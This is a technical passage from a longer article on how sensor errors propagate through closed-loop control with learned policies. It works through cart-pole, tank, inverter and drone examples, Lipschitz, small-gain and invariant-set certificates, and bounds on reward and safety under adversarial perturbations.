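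The guarantee must also cover errors that never die out. Some robust control methods assume that a disturbance has bounded *energy*, the sum of its squares over all time. Their guarantees don't apply to a sensor that is always wrong by 1 cm, because its error has infinite energy. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) instead uses peak-to-peak gains, like the 85 above, because an attacker can keep up a bounded error indefinitely.

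### Random and designed errors on the cart-pole

In 2019, Wang and colleagues compared random and designed errors on the cart-pole, a standard test problem. With their parameters and no control, a small lean of the pole grows by about 8% per 0.02-second step, so it doubles in less than 0.2 seconds.

The policy was trained for two million steps with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Its network had 16 ReLUs in each hidden layer and a continuous output. The usual reward was changed to penalise both deviations and large actions, so that the policy would remain stable in long runs. The comparison used a linear approximation of the cart and pole near the upright position, with an error only in the measured angle of the pole.

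The sensor error and the pole's deviation were both in units of 0.014 degrees. This was the largest sensor error for which a traditional method, based on the policy's Lipschitz constant, could guarantee a bounded deviation. At level 5, the sensor could be wrong by up to 0.07 degrees.

| Errors at level 5 | Simulated time | Largest deviation, in units | In degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, one million steps | 5.6 hours | 5.2 | 0.07 |
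| Designed, 2,500 steps | 50 seconds | 31.4 | 0.44 |

The random run had a standard deviation of 1.1 units, so the designed sequence moved the pole by almost 29 standard deviations. The designed sequence shows that the gain is at least 6.3. An engineer who saw only the random run might conclude that the pole never deviates by much more than the sensor error.

Wang and colleagues built the sequence with the same rule as above, taking the signs of the time-reversed impulse response. Because their policy was nonlinear, they split it into a linear part and a remainder, and ignored the remainder when designing the errors. Another sequence may therefore give a worse result than 31.4. For sensor errors below one unit, the designed errors moved the pole as far as the upper limit they prove in the same paper, so that limit is the exact worst case in this range.

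The experiment shows how far random and worst-case results can differ for one trained policy on a benchmark. The deviation of 0.44 degrees is small, and the experiment doesn't show a pole falling over.

In more recent simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, the size of the action errors was also a poor predictor of how far the plant deviated from its intended course. Under random actions, the plant strayed further at first than under the learned policies but ended up closer to the intended course. Because the plant was stable without control, the deviations caused by random actions did not accumulate.

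### Errors that exhaust the actuator

An actuator's limits can keep a plant's state bounded or make a deviation irreversible, depending on the growth factor a. Suppose the action can't exceed 1 in size. With a = 0.9, the next state is at most 0.9|x| + 1 in size, so no sequence of sensor errors can push the state from rest beyond 10. With a = 1.1, even the strongest action can't bring the state back once it passes 10 in size. The corresponding threshold for a = 1.2 was 5.

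In control theory, the *recover region* is the set of states that limited actions can bring back to rest within N steps. *Analytical Volume Analysis for the Finite-time Controllable Region* (2022) uses the term. For this plant, the region extends to 6.1 on each side for N = 10 and to 9.9 for N = 50, and it stays below 10 for any N.

With a policy of slope k = 0.6, clipped to the actuator's range, a sensor that always reads ε too low makes the state rise from rest towards 1.2ε. At 1.2ε, the reading is 0.2ε and the action is −0.12ε, which exactly cancels the plant's growth of 0.1 × 1.2ε. The actuator can supply this action as long as 0.12ε is at most 1, so for ε up to 8.33. In that range, no other sequence of errors of size at most ε can push the state further from rest. From any state within 1.2ε of rest, the next state without clipping is at most 0.5 × 1.2ε + 0.6ε = 1.2ε in size. The bound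 still holds with clipping, which weakens outward pushes and leaves inward ones strong enough to cancel the plant's growth.

With ε = 8, the state therefore stays within 9.6 forever. With ε = 9 and a sensor that always reads low by that amount, it moves through

0, 1, 2.1, 3.3, 4.6, 6.1, 7.7, 9.3, 10.03.

After these eight steps, the state's distance beyond 10 grows by at least 10% per step even with a perfect sensor, and the state passes 20 by step 70.

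Both cases have the same policy, with a Lipschitz constant of 0.6, and the same tightest per-step action certificate. For both values of ε, some sensor error can switch the action from one end of its range to the other, a change of 2.

Sensor errors of 8 are large compared with a recoverable range of 10, but other disturbances use up the same margin. If a plant disturbance of size up to W also acts, the condition becomes

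ε ≤ 8.33 − 10W.

With W = 0.8, the actuator has a fifth of its strength left for everything else, and the plant tolerates sensor errors of at most 0.33.

Reducing the slope k lowers the threshold further. Without a plant disturbance, the threshold is 10 divided by the sensor-error gain, at least for slopes up to 1.1. It falls from 8.33 at k = 0.6 to 5 at k = 0.2 and 0.91 at k = 0.11, although the Lipschitz constant improves each time. Braslavsky and Middleton, in *On the stabilization of linear unstable systems with control constraints*, note that earlier work often recommended gentle feedback to avoid problems with limited actuators. They find gentle feedback useful for plants that are stable without control but too sensitive for unstable ones. They propose switching between an ordinary linear controller and one that brings the state back in the shortest possible time.

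Stein's *Respect the Unstable* (2003), the printed version of a 1989 lecture, lists as a basic fact that loops with unstable components are "only locally stable". Similarly, *A System Level Approach to Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2020) proves, for a particular controller design with limited actuators, global stability for stable plants and local stability for unstable ones.

For small disturbances, the local guarantee is easy to prove because the actuator never reaches its limit, so the loop behaves linearly. *Local stabilization of an unstable parabolic equation via saturated controls* (2019) makes this argument for an unstable process spread over space. It adds that finding the safe region is much harder, because the region's size and the largest allowed disturbance depend on each other.

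Actuators and controllers also have a limited speed. Stein illustrates this with a person balancing a stick on one hand. A shorter stick tips faster, and a person can respond well only to movements up to about 2 cycles per second. Feedback can suppress disturbances at some frequencies only by amplifying them at others, and an unstable plant requires more amplification. By Stein's formula, some disturbances in the stick's position are amplified at least 2.2 times for a 1 m stick, 4.8 times for a 25 cm stick and 12 times for a 10 cm stick. These minimums apply to every controller with that speed limit, including one with a very small Lipschitz constant.

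### Would random testing reveal these failures?

A long test with random sensor errors would sometimes expose such loops before anyone relied on them. If separations grow by 5% per step, almost any disturbance reveals the problem within a few hundred steps. Slower growth is easier to miss. For ℓ = 1.005, the bound after 200 steps is 342δ, less than twice the 200δ for a loop without growth, but after 2,000 steps it is 4.3 million δ.

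Tests with random errors greatly understate the effect of a biased sensor, because independent errors mostly cancel. In the tank with k = 0.02, suppose the sensor error is uniformly random between −1 and 1 cm and independent at each step. The level then has a standard deviation of 0.058 cm, whereas a constant error of 1 cm shifts it by 17 times as much. At any given moment in a long test, the chance that the level is off by at least half a centimetre is below one in a quadrillion. The test also makes a smaller slope k look better, since halving k reduces the standard deviation to 0.041 cm but doesn't reduce the shift from a constant error.

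For the plant with the limited actuator, whether a random test finds the failure depends on how far the error limit ε exceeds the threshold. At ε = 8.4, just above the threshold, the state can cross 10 only from above 9.92, and only if the next sensor error is within 0.07 of its limit. A uniformly random error comes that close about once in 250 steps, and the state first needs other nearly extreme errors to get above 9.92. At ε = 9, these requirements are looser, so a long random test is more likely to find the failure. A test with a constant error finds it in eight steps.

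A stronger version of the objection is that sensor errors in practice are random, so the worst sequence doesn't matter. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises a related concern about training. An adversary that chooses the worst disturbance at every step can drive the system into states it can't recover from, which makes the training unstable or uninformative. One compromise is to limit how quickly disturbances can change. *TCRL* (2026), a method for training policies under safety constraints, does this for sensor errors by limiting how much the error can change between steps, based on the size of the previous error.

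In the oscillating loop, if the sensor error starts at zero and can change by at most 0.1 per step, the deviation stays below 14 instead of approaching 85. But the limit doesn't prevent the sensor from drifting slowly to a constant error, so the tank's level can still end up 1 cm too high. Whether the limit is reasonable depends on the sensor. A poorly calibrated sensor produces a constant error even without an adversary, and a vibration near the loop's own frequency can produce an error close to the sine wave in the table.

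If the errors are independent and random, an engineer can use their distribution to calculate how likely a large deviation is. This gives a probability, not a trajectory guarantee, and the calculation fails if the errors are correlated.

Some tests work better than random ones. For a linear loop, an engineer can apply a single pulse, record the response until it fades and add up the absolute values, which gives the exact worst-case gain. Sine waves of different frequencies reach 71 in the oscillating loop, compared with a worst case of 85. They can miss more in other loops, but the Stanford note shows that the worst case is at most 2n + 1 times the sine-wave result for a loop with n poles. For a nonlinear policy, as on the cart-pole, the pulse test gives only a good candidate for a harmful sequence, and the result depends on the size of the pulse and the state of the system when it is applied.

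## When an action bound does give a trajectory bound

Testing can show that a loop fails, but ruling out failure under every allowed sequence of errors requires a proof. An action certificate can be part of that proof if the engineer adds a premise about the plant. How strong the premise must be depends on whether the certificate shows that the action never changes or only limits how much it changes.

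### When no action changes

If sensor errors provably can't change the action at any state along the undisturbed run, the disturbed run is identical to it, as explained earlier for discrete actions. The argument is an induction over time, and it works provided that:

- the plant is deterministic, so the same state and action always lead to the same next state;
- both runs start in the same state, and sensor error is the only disturbance;
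- the policy uses only the current reading. A policy with integral action also stores a sum of past errors, and a wrong reading changes that sum even if it doesn't change the current action.

For example, a tank's level rises by 1 cm per step when the pump is on and falls by 1 cm when it is off. The policy switches the pump on if the reading is below the set-point and off otherwise. If the level starts 0.5 cm above the set-point, it alternates forever between 0.5 cm above and 0.5 cm below. Sensor errors smaller than 0.5 cm never change an action, so certificates at these two states cover an infinitely long run.

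If the error can reach 0.6 cm, the sensor may read −0.1 when the level is 0.5, and the pump then raises the level to 1.5. The engineer has no certificate for that level, so the induction stops. In this tank the level still returns to 0.5, because every allowed reading at 1.5 is positive.

On a different plant, a single wrong action can make the state diverge under the same policy. With a = 1.8 and actions of +1 and −1, the undisturbed state alternates between about 0.36 and −0.36. One wrong action at 0.36 moves the state to 1.64. Beyond 1.25, even the strongest action can't bring it back, so it grows to 1.96, 2.52, 3.54 and so on.

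Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about reward. If every action is provably unchanged, so is the total reward, but one step without a certificate makes the resulting guarantee useless or impractical to compute. They avoid per-step certificates by adding normally distributed noise to every observation and certifying the whole run. If a run without an attacker has some property with probability at least p, then under attack it has that property with probability at least

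Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, Φ is the normal distribution function, and B is the square root of the sum of all squared sensor errors in the run. The theorem applies to any yes-or-no property of a finite run, such as a total reward above some threshold or a water level that never leaves a given band. It therefore gives a kind of trajectory guarantee without a model of the plant, although estimating p takes many runs.

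The guarantee weakens over longer runs because B grows. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, a sensor error of 0.01 at each of 100 steps gives B = 0.1 and a guaranteed probability of 91%. After 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability falls to 20%.

With continuous actions, the induction usually fails even when every certificate holds. For example, the two-ReLU policy's action is −y limited to ±1. On a plant with a = 1 and sensor errors up to 0.2, a run from x = 6 stays at the action limit for the first five steps, so the state moves through 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, as it would with a perfect sensor. At x = 1, a reading of 0.8 changes the action from −1 to −0.8, and the state moves to 0.2 instead of 0. From then on, the engineer has to bound the distance between this run and the one with a perfect sensor.

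### When the loop damps action errors

Let f be the function that gives the plant's next state, and add an action error v to the policy's output:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)) + v(t)).

Write x° for the intended course, which is the run from the same starting state with v = 0. Three premises are enough for a trajectory guarantee:

- **Stability.** The loop is incrementally ISS to v. For two runs from the same state, this means that their distance never exceeds γ(largest difference between their action errors so far).
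- **Action certificate.** |π(x + d) − π(x)| ≤ η for every state x in a region S and every sensor error d of size at most ε.
- **Coverage.** S contains every state within γ(η) of the intended course.

Then |x(t) − x°(t)| ≤ γ(η) at every step.

To prove this, let v(t) = π(x(t) + d(t)) − π(x(t)). The run with a faulty sensor is then a run of the loop above with a perfect sensor and action error v. Suppose the state has been in S at every step before t. The certificate then bounds the size of every action error before t by η, so x(t) is within γ(η) of the course by stability, and therefore in S by coverage. The run starts on the course, and therefore in S, which completes the induction.

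The argument isn't circular, because the bound at step t uses only errors from earlier steps. When we split the action gap into two brackets earlier, the troublesome part was π(x) − π(x°), the policy's response to the drift. Here that response is part of the loop that the engineer has already proved stable.

For the scalar plant, γ(s) = s/(1−|p|) and η = |k|ε. The theorem therefore gives

|x(t) − x°(t)| ≤ |k|ε/(1−|p|),

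which is the exact sensor-error gain. Nothing is lost in this case.

Coverage can still fail if the trajectory bound extends beyond the certified region. Suppose a = 1.1 and k = 0.6, so that γ(η) = 2η, and the engineer has certified the policy only for |x| ≤ 0.5. With ε = 0.1, the certificate is η = 0.06 and the state stays within 0.12 of rest, well inside the region. With ε = 0.5, the bound of 0.6 exceeds 0.5, so the engineer has to certify a wider region before drawing any conclusion.

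The theorem can also be too conservative, because it treats an action error as an arbitrary disturbance. For example, the clipped tank loop with a = 1 tolerates bounded sensor errors of any size, but not a constant action error of 1.1. A proof based on action errors therefore works only for ε below 1, a restriction that a direct proof about sensor errors avoids.

### Following an expert's policy

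Al Makdah and colleagues prove a result of this type for a policy learned from an expert's demonstrations. The learned policy has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, and its action differs from the expert's by at most q at any state within a distance r of rest. With a sensor error of up to ε, the learned policy's action is within Lε + q of the expert's at the same true state. If one unit of action changes the next state by at most b, each step adds at most

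δ = b(Lε + q)

to the distance between the learner's run and the expert's.

Two properties of the expert's closed loop determine what happens to these additions. The number ℓ is the loop's Lipschitz constant, the most by which one step can multiply the distance between two runs. The number ρ, which must be below 1, limits how much of the state's distance from rest can remain after one step. The theorem requires Lε + q ≤ (1−ρ)r/b, which keeps the state within r of rest. The distance between the two runs after t steps is then at most the smallest of

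δ(1 + ℓ + … + ℓᵗ⁻¹), 2ρᵗ|x(0)| + δ(1−ρᵗ)/(1−ρ), and 2r.

The first bound is the accumulated sum from the previous section, so it has the same three growth cases, for ℓ below, equal to and above 1. The second bound holds because both runs approach rest and therefore approach each other. The third bound is the width of the region.

For ℓ = 1.2, ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.01, r = 1 and a start at distance 1, the bounds are:

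| Steps | From accumulated errors | From both runs approaching rest | Smallest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.07 | 1.22 | 0.07 |
| 14 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 455 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Exponential growth in the first bound therefore doesn't mean that the runs separate exponentially. An engineer who relied only on that bound would reject a loop whose lasting deviation is at most 0.1.

Al Makdah and colleagues test their method on a simulated vehicle that follows a reference path. The expert is a linear controller with a Lipschitz constant of 0.51. A policy trained with a Lipschitz limit of 1 copies the expert exactly, but one with a limit of 0.1 can't and follows the path less well. When the sensor error can reach 0.5, the first policy's tracking gets worse while the second's hardly changes. They see the same pattern on a simulated wheeled robot, with limits of 50 and 0.5 and an expert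 whose constant is 16.65.

This comparison measures each policy against its own performance with a perfect sensor, so a policy that never acts would score perfectly on robustness. The low Lipschitz limit also slows the vehicle's recovery. Minimizing the paper's cost function gives an expert with slopes of roughly 0.15 for position and 0.5 for velocity, which halves a deviation about every 3 seconds. The same controller scaled down to a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 would take about 15 seconds to halve it.

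However, the vehicle doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The condition on ρ requires the expert to bring the state closer to rest at every step. If the vehicle's position is off by 1 and its velocity is correct, no action can do this, because an action changes only the velocity in the first step. The vehicle's loop is linear and settles to rest, so it still has a finite disturbance gain. Proving this requires a measure of distance that weights position and velocity together. The experiment illustrates the trade-off between accuracy and sensitivity but doesn't confirm the trajectory bound.

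### When the plant is stable by itself

The composition theorem requires a proof that the loop is stable with the particular policy being used. The small-gain condition instead requires a stable plant and a policy whose Lipschitz constant is below a certain limit, so one calculation covers every such policy.

Let a = 0.5, and let the policy satisfy |π(y)| ≤ L|y|. The plant's gain from action to state is 1/(1−0.5) = 2. If X is the largest deviation up to some time, starting from rest, then

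X ≤ 2L(X + ε), so X ≤ 2Lε/(1−2L) if L is below 0.5.

For L = 0.4, the bound is 4ε. Under the linear policy with k = 0.4, deviations reach at most 0.44ε, so the bound is nine times too large. The bound is tight for k = −0.4, which reinforces deviations. The small-gain method gives the worst case over all policies with the same Lipschitz constant, including ones an engineer would not choose, so its condition excludes the stable slopes between 0.5 and 1.5.

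In some plants the condition isn't conservative at all. An inverter connects solar panels or a battery to the electricity grid. It can also raise or lower the local voltage by supplying or absorbing reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing net work. In a simplified model, the voltage responds fully within one control step and has no memory, so a = 0. Write v for the deviation from the intended voltage, in per cent, and X for the change in voltage per unit of action. With a policy of slope k, the loop is

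v(t+1) = −Xk(v(t) + d(t)).

For positive k, the loop is stable exactly when the small-gain condition Xk < 1 holds. With X = 0.5 and k = 1.5, Xk is 0.75 and the sensor-error gain is 0.75/(1−0.75) = 3. A sensor error of 0.1% can therefore cause a voltage deviation of up to 0.3%, with the worst case occurring when the error alternates in sign. A constant error of the same size shifts the voltage by only 0.04%.

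Now suppose a line goes out of service and power reaches the inverter by a longer route, raising X to 0.8. The product Xk becomes 1.2, so every deviation changes sign and grows by 20% per step. A deviation of 0.1% passes 5% after 22 steps, unless the inverter reaches its limit first, in which case the voltage keeps oscillating. The policy and its action certificate of 1.5ε haven't changed. To be safe in both configurations, the engineer needs a slope below 1/0.8 = 1.25, and has to know beforehand how large X can become.

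A second inverter can have the same effect. Suppose each of two inverters has a slope of 1.2, changes its own voltage by 0.5 per unit of action and changes its neighbour's by 0.4. Alone, each has Xk = 0.6 and is stable. Together, they overcorrect a shared deviation because each voltage responds to both actions. The combined factor is (0.5 + 0.4) × 1.2 = 1.08, so the deviation grows by 8% per step. Certifying each inverter separately wouldn't reveal this.

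### Bounding the action over a region

The Lipschitz constant gives a poor description of a policy with limited actions. Wang and colleagues instead use a bound on the policy's output over a whole range of readings, which interval methods and relaxations can compute. Their Theorem 1 concerns a stable linear plant that starts at rest, and it has three conditions:

- The policy's action never exceeds ū in size when the reading is at most ȳ.
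- The error in the plant model stays below a known limit as long as the signals that drive it stay below theirs.
- Actions of size at most ū, together with the allowed disturbances and model errors, can't push the reading above ȳ or those driving signals above their limits.

If all three conditions hold, the reading and the action stay within their limits forever. The proof is again by induction over time. If all past actions were at most ū, the current reading is at most ȳ, so the next action is also at most ū. The limits therefore define an invariant set. The static bound on the network establishes only the first of the three conditions.

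For a scalar plant with a known model, the third condition is ε + ū/(1−|a|) ≤ ȳ. Wang and colleagues use their Algorithm 1 to find suitable limits. It starts with ȳ = 0 and computes the largest possible action for that range of readings, then how far such actions could push the reading. If the result is larger than ȳ, the algorithm sets ȳ to the result plus a tiny margin and repeats. It succeeds when the range stops growing, and fails if the range exceeds the user's limits or is still growing after 200 rounds.

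With a = 0.5, the two-ReLU policy and ε = 0.1, the successive values of ȳ are

0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 1.5, 2.1, 2.1.

The range stops growing because the action can't exceed 1, which gives |x| ≤ 2. The small-gain method gives no bound here because the policy's Lipschitz constant is 1. Without the limit on the action, the values would roughly double each round and the algorithm would fail, even though the loop is stable.

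The bound of 2 is correct but loose, because the calculation assumes that the policy might push in the wrong direction at full strength. Wang and colleagues' remedy is to split the policy into a linear part and a remainder, combine the linear part with the plant, and apply the theorem to the remainder. They also need this split for plants that are unstable without control. The linear part must stabilise the plant, and it can be the policy's slope at rest or an average of linear bounds over a region.

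In the example, separating out the linear part −0.5y cancels the plant's memory, since 0.5x − 0.5x = 0. The remainder is at most 0.15 in size over the relevant readings, and the bound falls from 2 to 0.2, which is the exact worst case.

Wang and colleagues compared the invariant-set method with the Lipschitz-based one on the linearised cart-pole. The Lipschitz method could not certify sensor errors above 0.014 degrees, however large a tilt the user allowed. With an allowed tilt of 0.7 degrees, the invariant-set method certified errors 5.3 times as large, or about 0.07 degrees. The comparison favours the Lipschitz method, because Wang and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constant from samples and may have underestimated it. They also prove that their theorem applies whenever the Lipschitz method does.

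The true worst case lies between the tilt the designed attack produced and the limit the certificate guarantees. For sensor errors of 0.07 degrees (five of the paper's units), the attack tilted the pole by 0.44 degrees, and the certificate rules out more than 0.7 degrees. The gap may exist because the attack is not the strongest possible, because the certificate is loose, or both.

The method also works for discontinuous policies, which have no finite Lipschitz constant. Wang and colleagues certified a version of their controller whose output could take only certain discrete values. However, the theorem proves boundedness but not stability, so the state might keep moving within its limits even after all disturbances stop.

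The second condition also requires knowing how wrong the plant model can be. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues estimated the cart-pole's model from 100 short simulations with random actions. The certified region was close to the one for the true linearised model. But they estimated the model's error from 100 resampled versions of the data, so their limit on that error holds with high probability but isn't proven.

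### Using the direction of the response

Upper and lower limits on the policy's slope together distinguish a correction from a push in the wrong direction, which an upper limit alone doesn't do. Suppose the policy lowers its action by between s₁ and s₂ for each unit that the reading rises. Between any two states of the scalar plant, the policy then acts like a linear one with some slope s in that range, so one step multiplies the distance between them by |a − s|. If this factor is below 1 for every s from s₁ to s₂, the loop is incrementally ISS and the composition theorem applies.

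The two-ReLU policy has slopes between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5, the factor is at most 0.5 and the theorem gives |x| ≤ 2ε. The methods then compare as follows on this one loop, starting from rest:

| Bound on \|x\| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain with the Lipschitz constant | none | none | none |
| Invariant set, whole policy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Invariant set, linear part −y taken out | 0.2 | none | none |
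| Invariant set, linear part −0.5y taken out | 0.2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Limits on the slope from both sides | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |
| True worst case | 0.2 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

On this loop, taking out −0.5y gives the tightest bound in every column, although other methods match it in some. The bound depends heavily on which linear part is taken out. Although −y is the policy's exact behaviour near rest, taking it out gives no bound for ε = 0.5. Slope limits don't require this choice and work well for small errors, but they don't account for the limit on the action, which matters more when errors are large.

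Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*, extend two-sided slope limits to plants and policies with many variables. They set a lower and an upper limit on how strongly each action may respond to each observation. They then solve a semidefinite program (an efficiently solvable optimisation problem over matrices) to check whether every policy within these limits keeps the loop stable. The check doesn't use the network's weights, so it remains valid as training changes them, provided the slopes stay within their limits.

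One of their tests is a simulation of a standard model of the New England power grid with 39 nodes. Several neural networks adjust the mechanical power of the generators to bring the grid's frequency back to normal after a disturbance. Jin and Lavaei calculated the largest Lipschitz constant that they could certify for the networks:

| Information about the policies | Certified Lipschitz constant |
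|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant only | 0.4 |
| Also which observations each network receives | 0.6 |
| Also the direction of most responses | 1.1 |

The trained networks reduced the cost from the original controller's 50.8 to 23.9. Training without a limit on the slopes gave slightly better results at first, but performance began to fall after about 500 iterations and the controllers eventually destabilised the grid. In a second test, on aircraft flying in formation, the same three kinds of information gave certified constants of 0.8, 1.2 and 2.5.

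These figures require the plant to be stable before the networks are added, so Jin and Lavaei assume that a simpler controller has already stabilised it. The generators' angles must also stay within 60 degrees of each other, which limits the region. The highest figure, 1.1, also relies on response directions that Jin and Lavaei observed during training. Certifying the final policy would require proving that its slopes keep those directions throughout the region.

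A trained network that fails the check may still be stable. For linear plants, Jin and Lavaei show that failure means some controller in a broader class, with the same limits, would destabilise the plant.

Their guarantee concerns noise e added to the action during training. For a plant that starts at rest, it bounds the *energy* of the state, the integral of its squared size, by γ² times the energy of e, where γ is now a single number. An action certificate extends this to sensor errors. If the policy's Lipschitz constant is L, a sensor error of at most ε has the same effect as an action error of at most Lε. Because the energy bound holds up to every moment in time, the root-mean-square deviation of the state is at most γLε, even if the sensor error never ends. This does not bound the largest deviation, so it is weaker than a trajectory guarantee.

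### A recent proof for a landing drone

Zhang, Suganda and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-ESO*, use a Lipschitz limit in a closed-loop proof for robots such as drones. Near the ground, the air that a drone's rotors push down changes its lift, which makes landing difficult. Their neural network predicts this disturbance so the controller can cancel it. An *extended state observer*, a conventional program that infers a disturbance from the robot's measured motion, estimates the network's prediction error.

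The proof treats the closed loop as two connected systems, the robot's tracking error (its deviation from the intended position and velocity) and the observer's estimation error. Each is ISS when the other's effect is treated as a disturbance. The network connects them because a tracking error changes the network's inputs and therefore its prediction, which the observer must then correct.

With a network of Lipschitz constant L, the rate at which the observer's target changes is at most

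L(c × tracking error + estimation error) + a constant,

where c depends on the controller's settings. A smaller L makes the connection weaker, and a small-gain argument then shows that both errors eventually stay below a fixed limit. Zhang, Suganda and colleagues enforce L during training by limiting how much each layer can amplify its input.

The proof assumes a limit on how fast the true disturbance changes. Because the effect of the ground depends on the drone's height and speed, this is partly an assumption about the trajectory that the proof is meant to bound. An engineer could avoid this circularity by assuming the limit only within a region and then proving that the drone stays there, as in the coverage step of the composition theorem.

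The proof also assumes exact measurements of position and velocity, so it covers disturbances to the plant but not sensor errors. A sensor error would change the network's output by at most L times the size of the error, and it would also affect the observer and the tracking controller, whose fixed settings would bound their changes. Because both connected systems are ISS, it seems possible to treat these changes as further disturbances and obtain a larger but still finite limit. The network's error would have to enter the proof as a separate term, because the existing argument relies on the prediction changing at a limited rate, and a sudden jump in a sensor reading would make the prediction jump too.

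## What published robustness claims establish about a plant

The drone proof relies on a model of the drone to bound its tracking error, which is a physical quantity. Many published robustness results for learned controllers bound something else, such as the total reward or the network's output on certain inputs. An engineer who wants to know where the plant will go has to work out how much each kind of result helps.

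### Bounds on lost reward

A theorem by Zhang, Chen and colleagues connects a policy's sensitivity to its performance. For each state and each allowed sensor error, take the total variation distance between the policy's action distributions on the correct and the wrong reading, and let D be the largest of these distances. From any starting state, sensor errors then lower the expected discounted reward by at most

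2 [1 + γ/(1−γ)²] R D.

Here R is the largest possible size of a one-step reward, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number below 1. A reward t steps later is multiplied by γᵗ.

For γ = 0.99, the term in square brackets is 1 + 0.99/0.0001 = 9,901, so the bound is 19,802 RD. Because 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, the discounted total always lies between −100R and 100R, and no policy can lose more than 200R. The theorem is therefore informative only if D is below 200/19,802, or about 0.0101. This requires that, in every state, the worst allowed sensor error change the probability of any set of actions by no more than about one percentage point.

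| Discount factor γ | Theorem's bound | Largest possible loss | D at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 182 RD | 20R | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 19,802 RD | 200R | 0.010 |
| 0.999 | 1,998,002 RD | 2,000R | 0.0010 |

The constant is so large because the theorem covers every plant, including those that never recover from a wrong action. As with the discrete imitation errors earlier, runs with and without sensor errors separate within t steps with probability at most tD, and each later step can then lose up to 2R. Summing the discounted losses gives 2RD/(1−γ)², or 20,000 RD for γ = 0.99. In a stable loop, the effect of a wrong action would fade and the loss would be much smaller, but the theorem does not take stability into account.

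The condition on D is strict, as policies with normally distributed noise show. In the earlier example, where a sensor error moves the mean action by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, D is about 0.04 and the theorem's bound is 790R. Using the exact probability of separation instead of the estimate tD lowers the bound to 161R, which is still four-fifths of the largest possible loss.

For D to be as low as 0.0101, the mean can move by at most 2.5% of the standard deviation. In the one-square-metre tank, a 1 cm sensor error changes the flow by 0.1 litre per second, so the policy would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 4 litres per second. With k = 0.02, this noise alone would make the level vary with a standard deviation of about 4 cm, whereas a lasting sensor error of 1 cm shifts the level by only 1 cm.

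For a deterministic policy, D is 1 if any allowed error changes the action. Suppose the pump gets 2 volts on the correct reading and 2.001 volts on the wrong one. The action "2 volts" has probability 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the distance is 1, as it would be if the wrong reading gave 10 volts. The bound is then 99 times the largest possible loss. A per-step action certificate can't improve this bound unless η is zero, because total variation distance doesn't depend on how far apart two actions are.

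The theorem also compares a policy only with itself. In a three-state example by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, an adversary reduces an optimal policy's reward to zero but can't affect a policy that acts at random, which has D = 0 because it ignores its readings. Zhang, Chen and colleagues use the theorem mainly to justify their training penalty on action changes, and that penalty can be useful even when the bound is too large to be informative.

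### Certificates of total reward

Other methods avoid this constant by certifying the reward of a whole run directly. Kumar and colleagues add noise to the observations and allow an attack to change some of the actions, because a wrong action matters much less at some moments than at others. In Pong, for example, it matters less when the ball is far from the paddle. For Pong and a cart-pole, the average reward they guarantee under any attack within the limit is higher than what undefended policies achieved under one particular attack.

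Wu, Li and colleagues also certify reward in *CROP*. For a run of H steps with noise of standard deviation σ, their simplest bound on the average reward under attack is

(average reward without an attack) − 0.8 (ε√H/σ) × (range of possible rewards).

With σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the bound subtracts 80% of the range after 100 steps and the whole range from 158 steps on. A second bound, on percentiles, is tighter. After 100 steps, it guarantees that the median reward under attack is at least the 16th percentile of reward in the noisy runs without an attack.

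In *ReCePS*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) criticise the first bound as loose and say that CROP doesn't cover adversaries who adapt to what has happened so far. Their method finds the lowest average reward across all probability distributions of runs within a certain statistical distance of the unattacked one. It also covers an adversary who changes a limited number of actions, which is a disturbance at the actuator.

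All these methods measure the closed loop by running it many times, so the certificate applies only to the plant or simulator that produced the runs. If the tank later develops a leak, the engineer has to collect new runs.

A total reward can also hide a brief, dangerous excursion. Suppose the reward is minus the squared level error, and compare two one-hour runs of 1,800 steps. In the first, the level is always 1 cm too high, so the total is −1,800. In the second, the level stays at the set-point except during one surge, when it rises by 1 cm per step to 13 cm above the set-point and then falls at the same rate. The second run has the better total, −1,469, but it overflows the tank if the rim is 10 cm above the set-point.

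### Certifying safety instead of reward

Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, treat safety separately from reward because a reward mixes safety with efficiency. They expect attacks to be rare, and argue that during an attack it matters much more whether a vehicle crashes than whether it drives efficiently.

One published certificate is defined for a set of unsafe states, such as collisions. It is a number ε̄ such that no sequence of observation errors of size at most ε̄ can bring the plant into an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. The unsafe set has to consist of true states, because a condition such as "the car has hit something" is hard to express in the pixels of a camera image.

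TASC (tree-based adversarial safety certification) uses per-step certificates as one component. At each observation, it computes a set of actions that includes every action an allowed error could cause. A simulator then provides the next state for each action, and the procedure repeats from each new state.

The earlier tank with an on-off pump shows what this adds. Its level starts 0.5 cm above the set-point and moves by 1 cm per step. Per-step certificates alone couldn't cover sensor errors of up to 0.6 cm there. Following both actions gives:

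| Level, in cm | Possible readings | Possible actions | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.1 to 1.1 | on or off | 1.5 or −0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 to 2.1 | off | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | −1.1 to 0.1 | on or off | 0.5 or −1.5 |
| −1.5 | −2.1 to −0.9 | on | −0.5 |

No other levels can occur, so these four form an invariant set and the level never exceeds 1.5 cm. If the rim is 2 cm above the set-point, the tank is safe for any sensor error below 1.5 cm, but the action is guaranteed to stay the same only for errors below 0.5 cm.

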